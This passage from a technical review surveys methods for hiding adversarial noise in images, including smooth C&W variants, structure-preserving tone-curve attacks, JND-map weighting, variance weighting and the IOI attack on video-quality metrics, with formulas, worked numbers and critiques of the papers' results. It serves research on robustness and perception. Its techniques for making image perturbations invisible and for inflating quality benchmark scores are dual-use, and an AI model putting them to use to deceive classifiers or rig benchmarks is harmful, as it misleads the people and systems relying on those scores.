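Zhang and colleagues also attacked InceptionV3 and tested the altered images on variants of it. One variant first applied a bilateral filter, which blurs together only pixels with similar colours. With perturbations capped at an L2 size of 5, sC&W fooled this variant on 67% of images and C&W on 50%. Without the cap, C&W reached 82% and sC&W 68%, but the additional C&W images had plainly visible noise. Few of the altered images fooled an adversarially trained variant, with PGD2 achieving the highest success rate at 12%.

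### Magnifying the noise in a single image

Anyone who has the original can subtract it and see the noise. Zhang and colleagues wanted to expose the noise from the altered image alone. Their adversarial magnification recomputes every pixel as

mag(x) = (x − μ) / (βσ_local + (1 − β)σ_global)

where μ is the local average, σ_local the local standard deviation and σ_global the standard deviation of the whole image. They set β to 0.8 and compute μ with a bilateral filter, so that the average doesn't mix objects of different colours. (The printed formula for σ_local has an exponent of −1/2, which must be a misprint for 1/2.)

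Suppose σ_global is 50 grey levels. A sky pixel that deviates from its surroundings by 1 level, where σ_local is also 1, gets a value of 1 / (0.8 + 10), or 0.09. A hedge pixel that deviates by 25 levels, where σ_local is 25, gets 25 / (20 + 10), or 0.83. Magnification reduces the ratio between the two deviations from 25 to 9, so faint grain in smooth regions becomes visible.

In the photograph that Zhang and colleagues print, magnification reveals the noise of the other attacks but not that of sC&W. This is a fairly easy test for their attack, because magnification exposes roughness in smooth regions, which sC&W avoids. Magnification would also miss an attack that brightened a whole sky by 10 levels, because the local average would rise by 10 as well and subtracting it would remove the change. Zhang and colleagues add that software might still find statistical traces that people can't see.

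Keeping the noise smooth requires the most distortion in images with a few large, flat regions. One of the photographs that sC&W had to distort most is flat along stripes. Each stripe has to change almost as a unit, so the attacker has few independent choices.

### One change for every pixel of the same brightness

In *Structure Matters*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2019) present a structure-preserving attack that divides the pixels into groups and changes all pixels in a group by the same amount. This leaves few values to choose independently, but the attack allows larger changes in return. They reason that people recognize an image by its spatial structure, so a large change can look natural as long as it leaves that structure intact.

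The definition allows groups based on both position and brightness, but in the experiments the only division by position is between the colour channels. The program divides each channel's range into 255 intervals, and every pixel in an interval gets the same change, wherever it is in the image. For example, a sky pixel and a coat pixel with the same blue value get the same change in blue. In effect, the attack applies an arbitrary tone curve to each channel, as a photo editor does when adjusting brightness.

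The attacker adjusts the shared changes with PGD:

1. Start with a change of 0 for every interval.
2. Add each interval's change to all of its pixels and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient for each interval, which is the sum of its pixels' gradients.
4. Move each interval's change by a fixed step in the direction of the gradient's sign.
5. Clip the changes to the range from −δ to δ and repeat.

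A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, but this attack sets only 765 numbers. Peng and colleagues set the size limit δ to 20 grey levels out of 255, compared with 8 for ordinary PGD. On MNIST they used 0.4 of the full range, compared with 0.3. A predecessor, *Structure-Preserving Transformation* (2018), grouped pixels with exactly the same value and had no size limit, so its changes could become large enough to look unnatural.

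With their larger limit, the altered images fooled adversarially trained networks more often than PGD's, but the two attacks were about equally effective against ordinary networks. The strongest combination ran the structure-preserving attack first and then C&W. Adversarial training on the structure-preserving attack barely helped against white-box attacks, though it gave considerable protection against images made for another network.

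### Transfer and visibility

Peng and colleagues made altered images with one network and tested them on others. They defined transferability as 1 divided by the average gap between the first network's accuracy and each of the others'. On CIFAR-10, their method's transferability was 28.5% higher than PGD's and 386.75% higher than C&W's, so its average gap was about 22% smaller than PGD's and 79% smaller than C&W's.

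This score measures how consistent accuracy is across the attacked networks, not how much the attack lowers it, so an attack that changed nothing would score very high if the networks were already about equally accurate. Peng and colleagues therefore also report the accuracies. In the black-box tests, their attack, alone or in combination, generally lowered accuracy more than PGD or C&W did.

The larger limit probably explains much of this. When Peng and colleagues varied the settings, larger changes improved both white-box success and transfer. Using finer intervals helped the white-box attack only up to a point and tended to reduce transfer. In the transfer tests, PGD had its usual limit of 8, not 20, so the results don't show how much the structure contributed at equal perturbation size.

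In exchange, the perturbation is no longer invisible. A change of 20 levels is more than six times the change of about 3 levels needed to see a patch on a mid-grey background. Peng and colleagues accept this and aim only for an image that looks natural to someone who hasn't seen the original. They judged naturalness from their own examples, without outside observers.

The grouping also allows noise that Zhang and colleagues' operator would smooth away. Neighbouring intervals can shift independently, so pixels at 100 can move down to 80 while pixels at 101 move up to 121. On a wall with slight sensor noise, adjacent pixels that differed by 1 level can end up differing by 41. In a sky that brightens gradually from 180 to 190, the same effect can produce visible bands. Fewer, wider intervals would reduce this problem, but pixels on either side of a boundary could still move apart.

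Images may not have to look more altered to transfer well. *SCOOTER* (2025) collected human ratings of images from attacks with no fixed limit on perturbation size. For several of these attacks, it found no consistent relation between how visible an image's alteration was and how many other networks the image fooled.

### Measuring smoothness

In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) used three measures of smoothness to compare noise from different norms. For two of them, they smoothed the noise and recorded how much it changed. For example, averaging each pixel with its two neighbours leaves a row of +3s unchanged, but turns the −3 in a row of +3, −3, +3 into +1. They used a Gaussian blur for one measure and a filter that removes fine detail for the other, repeating the smoothing at ten strengths and giving the stronger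 ones less weight. For the third measure, they predicted each pixel from the values and slopes of its neighbours and recorded the error.

They write that they know of no earlier smoothness measures for adversarial attacks, but Dabouei and colleagues had used the blurring principle in 2019:

Ω(r) = ‖r − r∗h‖²

Here h is a blur of fixed width. Dividing Ω by the squared size of the perturbation gives the share of the noise that is rough. On one ImageNet network, this share was 83% for DeepFool and 3.6% for SmoothFool.

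Duhme and colleagues used the family of norms ‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), with L1 at p = 1 and L2 at p = 2. In the earlier example of four pixels that add 4, 3, 2 and 1 to a score for each level of change, an attacker who needs a total of 120 would make these changes:

| p | Changes to the four pixels | Largest jump between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30, 0, 0, 0 | 30 |
| 1.5 | 19.2, 10.8, 4.8, 1.2 | 8.4 |
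| 2 | 16, 12, 8, 4 | 4 |

A higher p spreads the change over more pixels and shrinks the jumps between them, but only because brightening any of the four pixels moves the score in the same direction. If the second and fourth had to get darker, the L2 solution would be 16, −12, 8, −4, with a jump of 28 between the first two. A norm doesn't depend on which pixels are neighbours, so it can't guarantee smooth noise.

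The measured averages partly follow the pattern in the table. Duhme and colleagues attacked nine networks on four sets of small or specialized images, varying p from 1 to 2 but not testing L-infinity. For each p, they chose the strength that reduced a network's accuracy to a third of its normal value. Smoothness rose with p and levelled off around 1.4. Sparsity peaked near 1.3 and fell most steeply between 1.4 and 1.8, so values between 1.3 and 1.5 gave the best compromise between the two. The best values for convolutional networks clustered around 1.3, while those for transformers were more scattered and usually higher.

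None of these measures depends on the image under the noise. In the five-pixel example, they would count the jump at the edge as roughness, although the edge helps hide it. The first sum in Zhang and colleagues' smoothing formula would be a better basis for a measure, because it gives a jump across that edge a hundredth the weight of a jump on the wall. Duhme and colleagues cite the smooth attack but did not test it.

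## 2020 to 2026: vision models and learned maps in place of plain variance

The structure maps of 2018 and 2019 allow more change where pixel values vary more. Just-noticeable-difference (JND) maps instead estimate how large a change can be before people notice it. Before attackers adopted JND maps, engineers had long used them in image and video compression to find detail that an encoder could discard.

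### Computing a JND map

Wang and colleagues compute the map in *Perception Improvement for Free* from a greyscale copy of the photograph. At each pixel they combine a threshold for texture masking, TM, with one for luminance adaptation, LA:

JND = TM + LA − C · min(TM, LA)

The luminance threshold depends on B, the average brightness around the pixel:

LA = 17 · (1 − √(B/127)) + 3, for B up to 127

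LA = 3 · (B − 127)/128 + 3, for B above 127

The threshold at black is 20 levels. Wang and colleagues omit the final 3 from the first line, so their threshold would fall to 0 at mid-grey and then jump to 3. This is probably a misprint, because Liu and colleagues include the 3 in the same curve.

The texture threshold comes from four directional filters, h₁ to h₄:

TM = maxₖ |x ∗ hₖ| · (m ∗ g)

Here x is the image, ∗ stands for filtering, m is an edge map, and g is a slight blur. One filter subtracts the weighted average of the row below the pixel from that of the row above. Another does the same with the columns on either side, and the remaining two compare opposite sides of a diagonal. If the row above averages 112, the row below averages 100, and the other three differences are smaller, the filters give 12.

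The last term of the JND formula subtracts a fraction C of the smaller threshold, because adding the two thresholds in full would overstate their combined masking effect. Wang and colleagues set C to 0.3, so a pixel with TM = 12 and LA = 5 has a threshold of 15.5 levels. Setting C to 0 would give the plain sum, 17, and setting it to 1 would give the larger of the two, 12.

This map avoids two problems of the earlier ones. It gives a flat patch of sky at brightness 200 a threshold of 4.7 levels, even though the patch's local standard deviation is 0. It also gives some of the highest thresholds to black pixels in dark areas, which can never change under the σ-map for colour images.

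### Keeping edges from counting as texture

The directional filters respond to any difference between opposite sides of a pixel, including a clean border between two plain surfaces. A border between grey levels of 80 and 140 gives a response of 60, five times that of the texture in the last example. But a stray dot on a clean border is easy to see, so the map should allow less change there.

The edge map m corrects this. A Canny edge detector finds the outlines in the image, and the program gives them a lower weight than other pixels. With a weight of 0.1 on outlines and 1 elsewhere, the border's texture threshold falls from 60 to 6. The blur then makes the weight change gradually around the outline.

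Wang and colleagues don't state their weights. A Canny detector normally outputs 1 on edges and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying by that output would keep texture masking only on the edges, where the map needs to remove it, so a programmer has to invert the output first. Unlike the σ-map, an edge detector can also protect diagonal lines. But it may mark short edges inside gravel or foliage and lower the allowance where noise would be well hidden.

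### AdvJND

*AdvJND* takes the larger of the texture and luminance thresholds, which is the same as setting C to 1. It then uses the map to rescale the noise from FGSM:

1. Compute the FGSM noise.
2. Compute a JND map for each colour channel and square it.
3. Divide the squared map by its largest value and multiply the noise by the result.
4. Divide every change smaller than ε/2 by four.
5. Add the noise to the image.

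With ε = 20 grey levels, the steps have this effect:

| Pixel's JND, relative to the highest in the image | Change after step 3 | Change after step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 20 |
| 80% | 12.8 | 12.8 |
| 60% | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| 30% | 1.8 | 0.45 |

The last change disappears when a program rounds the image to whole grey levels. (Step 4 has to ignore the sign of the change. The printed rule doesn't, so it would shrink all darkening changes to a quarter.)

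AdvJND squares the thresholds to widen the gap between detailed and smooth regions. The squared thresholds are only about 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, too small for a successful attack, so AdvJND keeps their proportions and discards their absolute size. As a result, the map no longer indicates whether a change is visible. The pixel with the highest threshold always gets the full ε, even if ε is several times that threshold. If every pixel in an image has the same threshold, all the noise stays at full strength.

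AdvJND also puts more noise along edges, on the assumption that it is harder to see there. Its noise gathers along the outline of a pair of trousers in an image from FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, whereas a method that used an edge detector to protect edges would have limited the noise there.

The table gives classification accuracy under each attack, with ε = 0.2, or 51 grey levels. The last column covers 1,925 ImageNet photographs.

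| Attack | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.33% | 83.4% | 97.82% |
| FGSM | 12.94% | 9.02% | 43.64% |
| FGSM with JND | 29.48% | 9.22% | 58.49% |
| Iterative FGSM | 5.69% | 7.51% | 1.3% |
| Iterative FGSM with JND | 16.57% | 7.52% | 2.44% |

The map weakens the one-step attack considerably on two of the three data sets. It hardly affects the iterative attack on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but a limit of 51 levels is so high that iterative FGSM fools almost every network anyway. The map made more difference at lower values of ε. The attacks lose the most strength on FashionMNIST because its plain garments and backgrounds have little texture.

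The evidence on image quality consists of example pictures and plots of their edge directions, with no similarity score or viewer ratings. In the examples, iterative FGSM with the map at ε = 0.2 looks about as good as plain iterative FGSM at ε = 0.01, and it fools the network more often. With the map, ε applies in full only to the pixels with the highest thresholds, so the larger ε doesn't mean that the map hides twenty times as much noise. At ε = 0.08, iterative FGSM with the map produced pictures that looked similar to DeepFool's. Its success rate was 97.45%, compared with 96.36% for DeepFool, and it took half the time (0.7 seconds per image instead of 1.41).

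### JND limits in a transfer attack

Wang and colleagues can't see the target network's gradients, so they create the altered images on a substitute network and hope that the images also fool the target. This takes larger perturbations than a white-box attack.

Their spatial version changes the step size in iterative FGSM:

xᵗ⁺¹ = xᵗ + (α/T) · JND · sign(g)

Here g is the substitute's gradient, T is the number of steps and α is a strength setting. Over all T steps, a pixel's value can change by at most α times its threshold. The map is applied at every step, so each new gradient is computed on an image that already contains the uneven noise, which doesn't happen when an attacker rescales the noise only after the last step.

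An α of 1 would keep every change within its threshold, but Wang and colleagues used values from 2.2 to 2.35 because informal tests suggested that occasionally exceeding a threshold does little harm. In their one-step attack, though, nearly every pixel exceeds its threshold by the same factor. In the sky, where the threshold is 4.7 levels, the iterative version with α = 2.35 can change a pixel by 11 levels, not much less than the 14 that the ordinary attacks allow at every pixel.

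### Moving the attack into frequencies

Wang and colleagues' frequency version changes whole patterns instead of single pixels. It divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG also uses:

X = D x Dᵀ

D is a fixed 8 × 8 matrix. The transform represents a block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, ranging from a uniform tone to fine ripples, and each entry of X is the strength of one pattern.

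A frequency JND model then gives each pattern a threshold. It multiplies one factor for people's sensitivity to ripples of that width by another for masking by the block's own content. The attack raises or lowers the strengths directly:

Xᵗ⁺¹ = Xᵗ + (β/T) · JND_f · G

JND_f holds these thresholds, β sets the attack's strength, and G is the gradient for each pattern. The program computes G by applying the same transform to the pixel gradient. After each step, the inverse transform turns the result back into an image.

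This update uses the size of the gradient as well as its sign, so patterns with little influence on the classifier barely change. The update doesn't guarantee that the total change stays within the thresholds, although Wang and colleagues state this as a constraint on the attack. In practice, β alone controls how large the changes get.

### Quality at equal success

Wang and colleagues altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs using one network and tested them on six others, three of them adversarially trained. They applied both versions to three attacks: FGSM, MIM, which adds momentum from earlier gradients, and DIM, which also randomly transforms the image before computing each gradient. They adjusted the strengths to bring the average success rates close together. FSIMc is a computed similarity score with a maximum of 1. For the viewer score, ten volunteers saw altered photographs beside the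 originals for two seconds each and rated them from 1 (bad) to 5 (almost imperceptible distortion).

| Attack | Average success | FSIMc | Viewer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 27.8% | 0.762 | 1.79 |
| FGSM, spatial JND | 27.8% | 0.814 | 2.88 |
| FGSM, frequency JND | 29.8% | 0.915 | 3.79 |
| MIM | 38.6% | 0.815 | 2.12 |
| MIM, spatial JND | 38.8% | 0.855 | 3.17 |
| MIM, frequency JND | 39.5% | 0.928 | 3.80 |
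| DIM | 49.5% | 0.816 | 2.15 |
| DIM, spatial JND | 50.3% | 0.851 | 3.15 |
| DIM, frequency JND | 50.5% | 0.921 | 3.58 |

The volunteers clearly preferred the JND versions, especially the frequency ones. Their ratings are stronger evidence than a computed score alone, though there were only ten of them. The best average rating was 3.80, below 4, the score for slight distortion, so the changes remained visible at these strengths.

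Wang and colleagues say that the improvement comes "for free", but this is true only of the average success rate. On the three ordinary networks, the frequency version of DIM succeeded on about 55% of images, compared with 67% for plain DIM. On the adversarially trained networks, the figures were 46% and 32%. The spatial version hardly shifts success from one group to the other.

They also weakened the ordinary attacks until their FSIMc scores matched those of the JND versions. The spatial JND versions then had success rates 1.9 to 4.5 percentage points higher than the ordinary attacks, and the frequency JND versions 10.1 to 13.1 points higher.

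Later attacks choose the frequencies differently. IFAP, reported in January 2026, fits the noise to the image's spectrum. In *Frame the adversary*, Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026) replace the fixed wave patterns with non-orthogonal transforms, whose patterns can overlap and whose frequencies needn't be set in advance. They use these transforms to define the permitted perturbations and optimize over that set, so the search and the constraint match, unlike in Wang and colleagues' update. They report that the attacks are highly effective, even on network designs the attacker hasn't seen.

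### Normalized Variance Weighting

Karli, Sen and Temizel (2022), in *Improving Perceptual Quality of Adversarial Images Using Perceptual Distance Minimization*, went back to the σ-map but used it as a multiplier instead of a bound. One use they have in mind is CAPTCHAs, images that people should be able to read but software should not, where visible noise would distract the reader. They first normalize the map:

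Vᵢⱼ = σᵢⱼ / √(Σ σ²)

The sum runs over all pixels. In a one-step attack such as FGSM, the program then multiplies the finished noise by V. In an iterative attack, it multiplies the total noise by V after every step.

The formula printed in Karlı (2022), *Attack Independent Perceptual Improvement of Adversarial Examples*, can't be quite right. Karlı writes that the weights are all 1 in an image with equal variance everywhere, and that the normalization should leave the L2 size of the noise roughly unchanged. But in a 299 × 299 image of this kind, the formula would make every weight 1/299, and the noise would almost vanish. Multiplying V by the square root of the number of pixels would satisfy both conditions for FGSM noise.

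Applying the weights after every step makes their effect much more uneven than applying them once at the end. Suppose an attack takes ten steps of one grey level in the same direction, with a limit of ten levels, and two pixels have weights of 0.5 and 1.5. Weighting the finished noise would change them by 5 and 15 levels. With weighting after every step, the first pixel never changes by more than 1 level, because each multiplication halves its accumulated change. The second still reaches 15.

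The weighting lowered the success rate considerably at a fixed attack strength, so Karli and colleagues fixed the success rate instead and let the strength vary. They don't report the size of the drop. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, with LPIPS multiplied by 100. The ImageNet photographs come from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks.

| Test | Success rate | LPIPS, plain | LPIPS, weighted | L2, plain | L2, weighted |
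|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 40% | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 60% | 7.42 | 6.85 | 1.14 | 1.18 |
| CIFAR-10, iterative FGSM | 70% | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet, FGSM | 40% | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| ImageNet, iterative FGSM | 70% | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| ImageNet, C&W | 100% | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

LPIPS improved in every row, by 8 to 43%, even where the L2 size rose. The weighted attack often needs more total noise because it puts much of that noise on pixels that matter less to the classifier. But with C&W on a second network, Inception-V3, LPIPS stayed at 0.33 while L2 rose from 0.38 to 0.45.

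Karli and colleagues also ran FGSM and iterative FGSM with the σ-map as a per-pixel bound. This gave a higher LPIPS than weighting at every success rate they tried. They did not have people rate the images, so all of these comparisons rely on LPIPS.

Karli and colleagues' other method takes an image that already fools the classifier and, without using a structure map, moves it towards the original in up to ten small steps. The steps are chosen to reduce LPIPS and stop before the correct label returns. For FGSM on the ImageNet photographs, at a success rate of 40%, this method alone reduced LPIPS from 0.14 to 0.03, the weighting alone reduced it to 0.08, and the two together reduced it to 0.02. This method has an advantage in the comparison because it minimizes LPIPS, the same score used to judge it. It also requires gradients at every step, whereas the weighting takes one multiplication.

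The weighting works best for photographs that combine texture with a plain sky, wall or sea. It made little difference to an umbrella picture that had high variance almost everywhere. A picture of a flag with a large smooth background and a narrow strip of detail looked worse with the weighting, and Karlı suggests leaving it out for such images.

### Weights that change during the attack

All the maps so far depend on the image, not on the particular change the attacker is about to make. Clements and Lao (2022), in *In Pursuit of Preserving the Fidelity of Adversarial Images*, compute new weights before every PGD step. Their rule-adjustable distance between two images x and y is in effect

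RAD(x, y) = maxₙ ρₙ · |xₙ − yₙ|

where ρₙ is the weight of colour value n. Each step can change that value by up to 1/ρₙ, so a high weight means a small step. An ordinary L-p limit still caps the total perturbation.

They tried three rules for setting the weights, based on Otsu's method, variance and SSIM. Otsu's method finds brightness thresholds that divide the pixels into groups with little variation inside each, and the first rule penalizes changes that would carry a pixel across a threshold. With a threshold at 120, for example, brightening a pixel from 118 to above 120 is penalized more than darkening it. The variance rule is meant to protect smooth areas. The SSIM rule makes a trial step and compares the small window around each pixel before and after. It is meant to protect the places where the step does the most damage.

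As printed, the variance weights do the opposite. They are highest where the variance is highest, so they would allow the smallest steps in textured areas and unlimited steps on a flat wall. The SSIM weights have the same problem, because SSIM is lowest where the trial step does the most damage. The code presumably inverted both sets of weights.

Clements and Lao compared how often the attacks fooled a CIFAR-10 network at matched SSIM. Plain PGD succeeded on 76.9% of images, the Otsu rule on 87.7%, the variance rule on 92.3% and the SSIM rule on 93.9%. On an adversarially trained network, the rates were 63.4%, 68.1%, 76.0% and 79.6%, in the same order.

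They also asked 86 people, the largest group of raters in any of these studies, to rate altered images from 1 (best) to 5. For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, PGD scored 3.87 and the three rules scored between 2.90 and 2.99. On ImageNet, PGD scored 2.24, the Otsu rule 1.94, the SSIM rule 1.67 and the variance rule 1.58. All three rules were rated better than PGD, but their noise was also smaller. On CIFAR-10, PSNR was 32.3 decibels for PGD and 37.2 for the variance rule, so the ratings don't show how much of the improvement came from better placement of the noise.

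The ImageNet ratings may also describe amplified noise. Clements and Lao limited each change to 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, and amplified the noise tenfold for display. They report root-mean-square errors between 0.055 and 0.072. This error can't exceed the largest change, so they probably measured the amplified images.

### Two attacks called GreedyFool

Liu and colleagues combine four visibility factors in one penalty: luminance adaptation, the Weber–Fechner law, texture masking and the eye's different sensitivity to red, green and blue. To find how strong a change looks, they count the just-noticeable steps between the background brightness I₀ and the new brightness I:

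Ps = k · Σ 1/JND(i), for i from I₀ to I − 1

The constant k puts the result on a scale from 0 to 255. JND here is the luminance curve alone, without texture. Brightening a pixel from 0 to 20 crosses only about 1.3 steps, whereas going from 127 to 147 crosses about 6.2. The same change of 20 levels therefore counts almost five times as much against mid-grey as against black. The total penalty is

Loss = Σ λ_c · Ps / SD

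summed over every changed pixel and colour channel c. SD is the local standard deviation, as in Luo and colleagues' distance. The channel weights λ are 0.299 for red, 0.587 for green and 0.114 for blue, so a change in green costs about five times as much as one in blue.

The attack needs only the classifier's output probabilities. It starts with 200 random candidates, each specifying a pixel's position and a colour change, and improves them over 60 generations by mixing candidates and keeping the better ones. A candidate's score is its effect on the classifier divided by its visibility penalty. The program then adds the highest-scoring changes to the image until the attack succeeds. This took 38 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 95 per ImageNet photograph.

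Liu and colleagues report a success rate of 100% on 1,000 images for both targeted and untargeted attacks. The attack has no limit on the total penalty, so it can keep adding changes until the image fools the classifier. The penalty can also be low even when a single pixel stands out. One of their CIFAR-10 examples changes a single pixel by 210 levels but has a penalty of only 0.34, lower than another example whose largest change is 72 levels. Luo and colleagues' distance has the same weakness, and adding vision factors doesn't fix it.

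GreedyFool, a white-box attack by Dong and colleagues, uses a learned structure map instead of a formula. The map comes from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to produce outputs that a second network can't distinguish from real examples. It guides the attack's first choice of pixels. A learned map can in principle respond to objects and larger patterns. But it is trained to fool another network, and people may still notice changes that a network misses. Dong and colleagues suggest trying the map next in L2 and L-infinity attacks.

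### The same maps in watermarking

A watermark is also a small change to an image, but it carries a message that software can read. Fernandez (2025), in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*, describes a JND map that combines luminance adaptation with contrast masking and rescales the result for each colour channel. *Active Image Indexing* (2022) details such a map, which measures contrast with a Sobel filter, another that compares opposite sides of a pixel, and multiplies the threshold by 0.24 for red, 0.12 for green and 0.63 for blue. Blue can therefore change five times as much as green, the same ratio as in Liu and colleagues' penalty. *Watermark Anything with Localized Messages* (2024) computes its map from the image's brightness and uses a parameter to balance luminance against contrast masking.

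Watermarking research tests noise placement more cleanly than most of the attack papers do. *CASIAL* (2026) compared watermarks with and without a JND map at nearly the same PSNR (40.82 and 40.79 decibels), so the total change was almost equal. The map raised SSIM from 0.9673 to 0.9779 and cut LPIPS from 0.0202 to 0.0074. Without it, the network tended to put strong changes on smooth backgrounds.

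*Mask Image Watermarking* (2025) compared a JND map with two training penalties, one from a GAN and one from LPIPS, at similar PSNR and SSIM. The map removed many visible artefacts, and software could still locate and read the watermark about as well as before. The same map usually hinders an attacker more, because a watermark's designer can train the decoder along with the watermark to find the message in textured areas, while an attacker has to fool a classifier that may depend on smooth ones.

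## 2021 to 2024: comparing the maps and finding where they fail

Most papers that introduced a structure map compared it with ordinary attacks rather than with other maps. In *IOI* (short for Invisible One-Iteration, 2024), Shumitskaya, Antsiferova and Vatolin compared their map with three earlier ones and asked 685 people to judge the results. Their comparison showed some of the maps' weaknesses. Other weaknesses follow from the maps' formulas, and several of these are supported only by calculation.

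### Attacking a quality score

IOI attacks no-reference quality metrics, which rate how good an image or video looks without comparing it to an undistorted original. Public benchmarks for video compression use such metrics, so developers could raise their ranking with an encoder that adds the right noise to every frame. The noise has to be hard to see, because some benchmarks also publish viewers' opinions. Encoders are also judged on speed, so IOI computes only one gradient per frame.

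Shumitskaya and colleagues measure success by relative gain, the rise in the score divided by the metric's full range. On a scale from 0 to 100, a rise from 60 to 67 is a gain of 7%.

### Weights and frequencies

The attack starts with FGSM noise and multiplies it by a structure map. For each pixel and colour channel, the program computes the standard deviation σ and the mean m in a window three pixels wide, then takes their ratio:

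γ = σ / m

It divides every ratio by the largest one in the image, γ_max, and turns the result into a weight:

w = √(γ/γ_max) if γ/γ_max is at least 0.01, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the largest ratio in an image is 0.5. Foliage with a deviation of 0.1 around a mean of 0.4 has a ratio of 0.25 and a weight of 0.71. Sky with a deviation of 0.003 around a mean of 0.8 has a ratio of 0.00375, which is 0.75% of the largest, so its weight is 0.

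When two regions have the same deviation, dividing by the mean puts more noise in the darker one. This agrees with the luminance threshold curve in the dark half of the scale, where the σ-map for colour images does the opposite. In the lighter half, the threshold rises with brightness, so the division wrongly puts less noise in brighter regions. Unlike the σ-map, the formula also doesn't take the smaller of two directional deviations, so a clean vertical edge can get a high weight.

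The frequency step uses a Fourier transform, which represents the whole image as a sum of wave patterns. The program protects the patterns that are strongest in the original, 7% of them in photographs and 5% in video frames, and removes them from the noise. Shumitskaya and colleagues call the protected part low-frequency. The rule actually selects by strength, but in most photographs the strongest patterns are also the broad ones. Their formula for the altered image has three terms, which simplify to

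I* = I + w · H(n)

where I is the original, n the FGSM noise and H the operation that removes the protected patterns. What remains is mostly fine grain, and the weights then reduce it in smooth regions.

They also prove an upper limit on the largest change to any pixel, but it is too loose to be useful. For random-sign noise with ε = 0.1 in a 299 × 299 pixel photograph, the limit is about 25, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

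### Matching speed and gain

To compare image quality fairly, Shumitskaya and colleagues held speed and gain fixed. They allowed each attack one gradient computation, which takes up most of the running time. They ran IOI first and recorded its gain on each image. For each of the other attacks, they raised the strength in small steps until the attack matched IOI's gain on that image, or until five steps had brought no improvement.

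Competing methods included Normalized Variance Weighting (NVW), AdvJND and an attack on quality metrics that Korhonen and You published in 2022. Their attack multiplies the gradient by a map from a Sobel filter, which compares the neighbors on opposite sides of each pixel, to keep the noise in textured areas.

The matching worked on the metric PaQ-2-PiQ, where the gains of IOI, FGSM and the three other map-based attacks lay between 6.6% and 7.4%. It failed on Hyper-IQA, where IOI gained 7.86%, AdvJND 4.09%, NVW 0.70% and the Sobel attack 0.42%. The search had raised the strength of the competing attacks with little extra gain, so their images contained a lot of useless noise and the quality scores for Hyper-IQA favour IOI.

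The table therefore gives results for PaQ-2-PiQ on 1,000 photographs and 12 short videos. The viewer scores come from the study described in the next subsection.

| Attack | SSIM, photographs | PSNR, photographs | LPIPS, photographs | LPIPS, videos | Viewer score, videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.884 | 33.6 | 0.134 | 0.195 | 1.95 |
| NVW | 0.897 | 34.7 | 0.120 | 0.178 | 2.16 |
| Sobel map | 0.872 | 33.1 | 0.151 | 0.204 | 2.06 |
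| AdvJND | 0.740 | 29.5 | 0.208 | 0.153 | 1.76 |
| IOI | 0.950 | 33.4 | 0.059 | 0.098 | 2.97 |

IOI has by far the best SSIM and LPIPS, although its PSNR is slightly lower than plain FGSM's. It changes the photographs about as much in total as FGSM does, but in places and patterns that affect SSIM and LPIPS less. NVW improves only a little on FGSM, and the Sobel map makes the photographs slightly worse than FGSM does.

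Shumitskaya and colleagues trace the differences to the maps. They print the four maps for one image and point out that NVW and AdvJND give weight to its noisy background, which often leads to visible distortion in smooth regions. NVW takes a square root, so a background that varies by one grey level gets a seventh of the weight of foliage that varies by 51. AdvJND's weights never reach zero, because its luminance threshold is above zero even on a blank wall. IOI's cut narrowly removes the one-level background if its brightness is 0.8 and the largest ratio in the image is 0.5. At a brightness of 0.7, the same noise lies above the cut and gets a weight of 0.11.

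They object that the Sobel map's non-zero weights cover too little of the image, which may limit the strength of the attack. This matters most when the attacker has only one step. With 10 steps and a gain of 13%, the Sobel attack had a better LPIPS than IOI (0.035 against 0.043), and it still did after 20 steps (0.029 against 0.035). By then NVW had nearly caught up with IOI, at 0.038. An attacker with time for 20 steps therefore has little reason to prefer IOI's map.

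The experiments also don't test IOI's weights without its frequency step, so the improvement over NVW may come from the weights or the frequency step. The frequency step makes the attack vulnerable to resizing, which removes fine grain. Shrinking the videos to 80% of their size cut the average gain from 14.6% to 1.0%, while compressing them only cut it to 12.2%.

### What 685 viewers preferred

For the viewing study, Shumitskaya and colleagues attacked 12 three-second videos, adding more noise than they had to the photographs so that people could tell the attacks apart. Participants recruited online watched two altered versions of the same video, one after the other, and chose the one that looked better. They could replay the videos or answer that they couldn't choose. Each person compared 12 pairs, including two checks with an obvious answer, which 200 people failed. The remaining 685 people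 gave 8,220 responses, or 12 each, so this total seems to include the checks.

A Bradley–Terry model turned these choices into one score per attack. IOI scored highest at 2.97, followed by NVW at 2.16. If the scores are on the model's usual logarithmic scale, viewers would prefer IOI to NVW in about 69% of direct comparisons.

The lead depended on the scene and was largest for a video of branches against a smooth blue sky, where IOI scored 4.05 and the next-best attack scored 2.20. In "Rush Hour", which has a very noisy background, AdvJND and the Sobel attack both scored higher than IOI. IOI came first in the other eleven videos, but its confidence interval did not overlap with any other attack's in only two of them. This pattern fits the explanation based on smooth regions, since a map can make little difference in an image that is noisy everywhere.

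### Outliers

An outlier is a single pixel that differs sharply from its neighbours, such as a faulty sensor pixel or a glint. The figures for outliers and for the three failures that follow are calculations from the published formulas, not measurements, unless a study is named.

In a flat field at 0.5 with one pixel at 0.9, every 3 × 3 window that contains this pixel has a standard deviation of 0.4 × √8/9, or about 0.126. The eight pixels around the outlier have the same value as the rest of the field, but their local deviation is typical of texture. Changing one of them by 0.05, almost 13 grey levels, adds only 0.4 to the 2018 distance. Two pixels away from the outlier, the local deviation is 0, and the same change adds an unlimited amount unless the program sets a limit.

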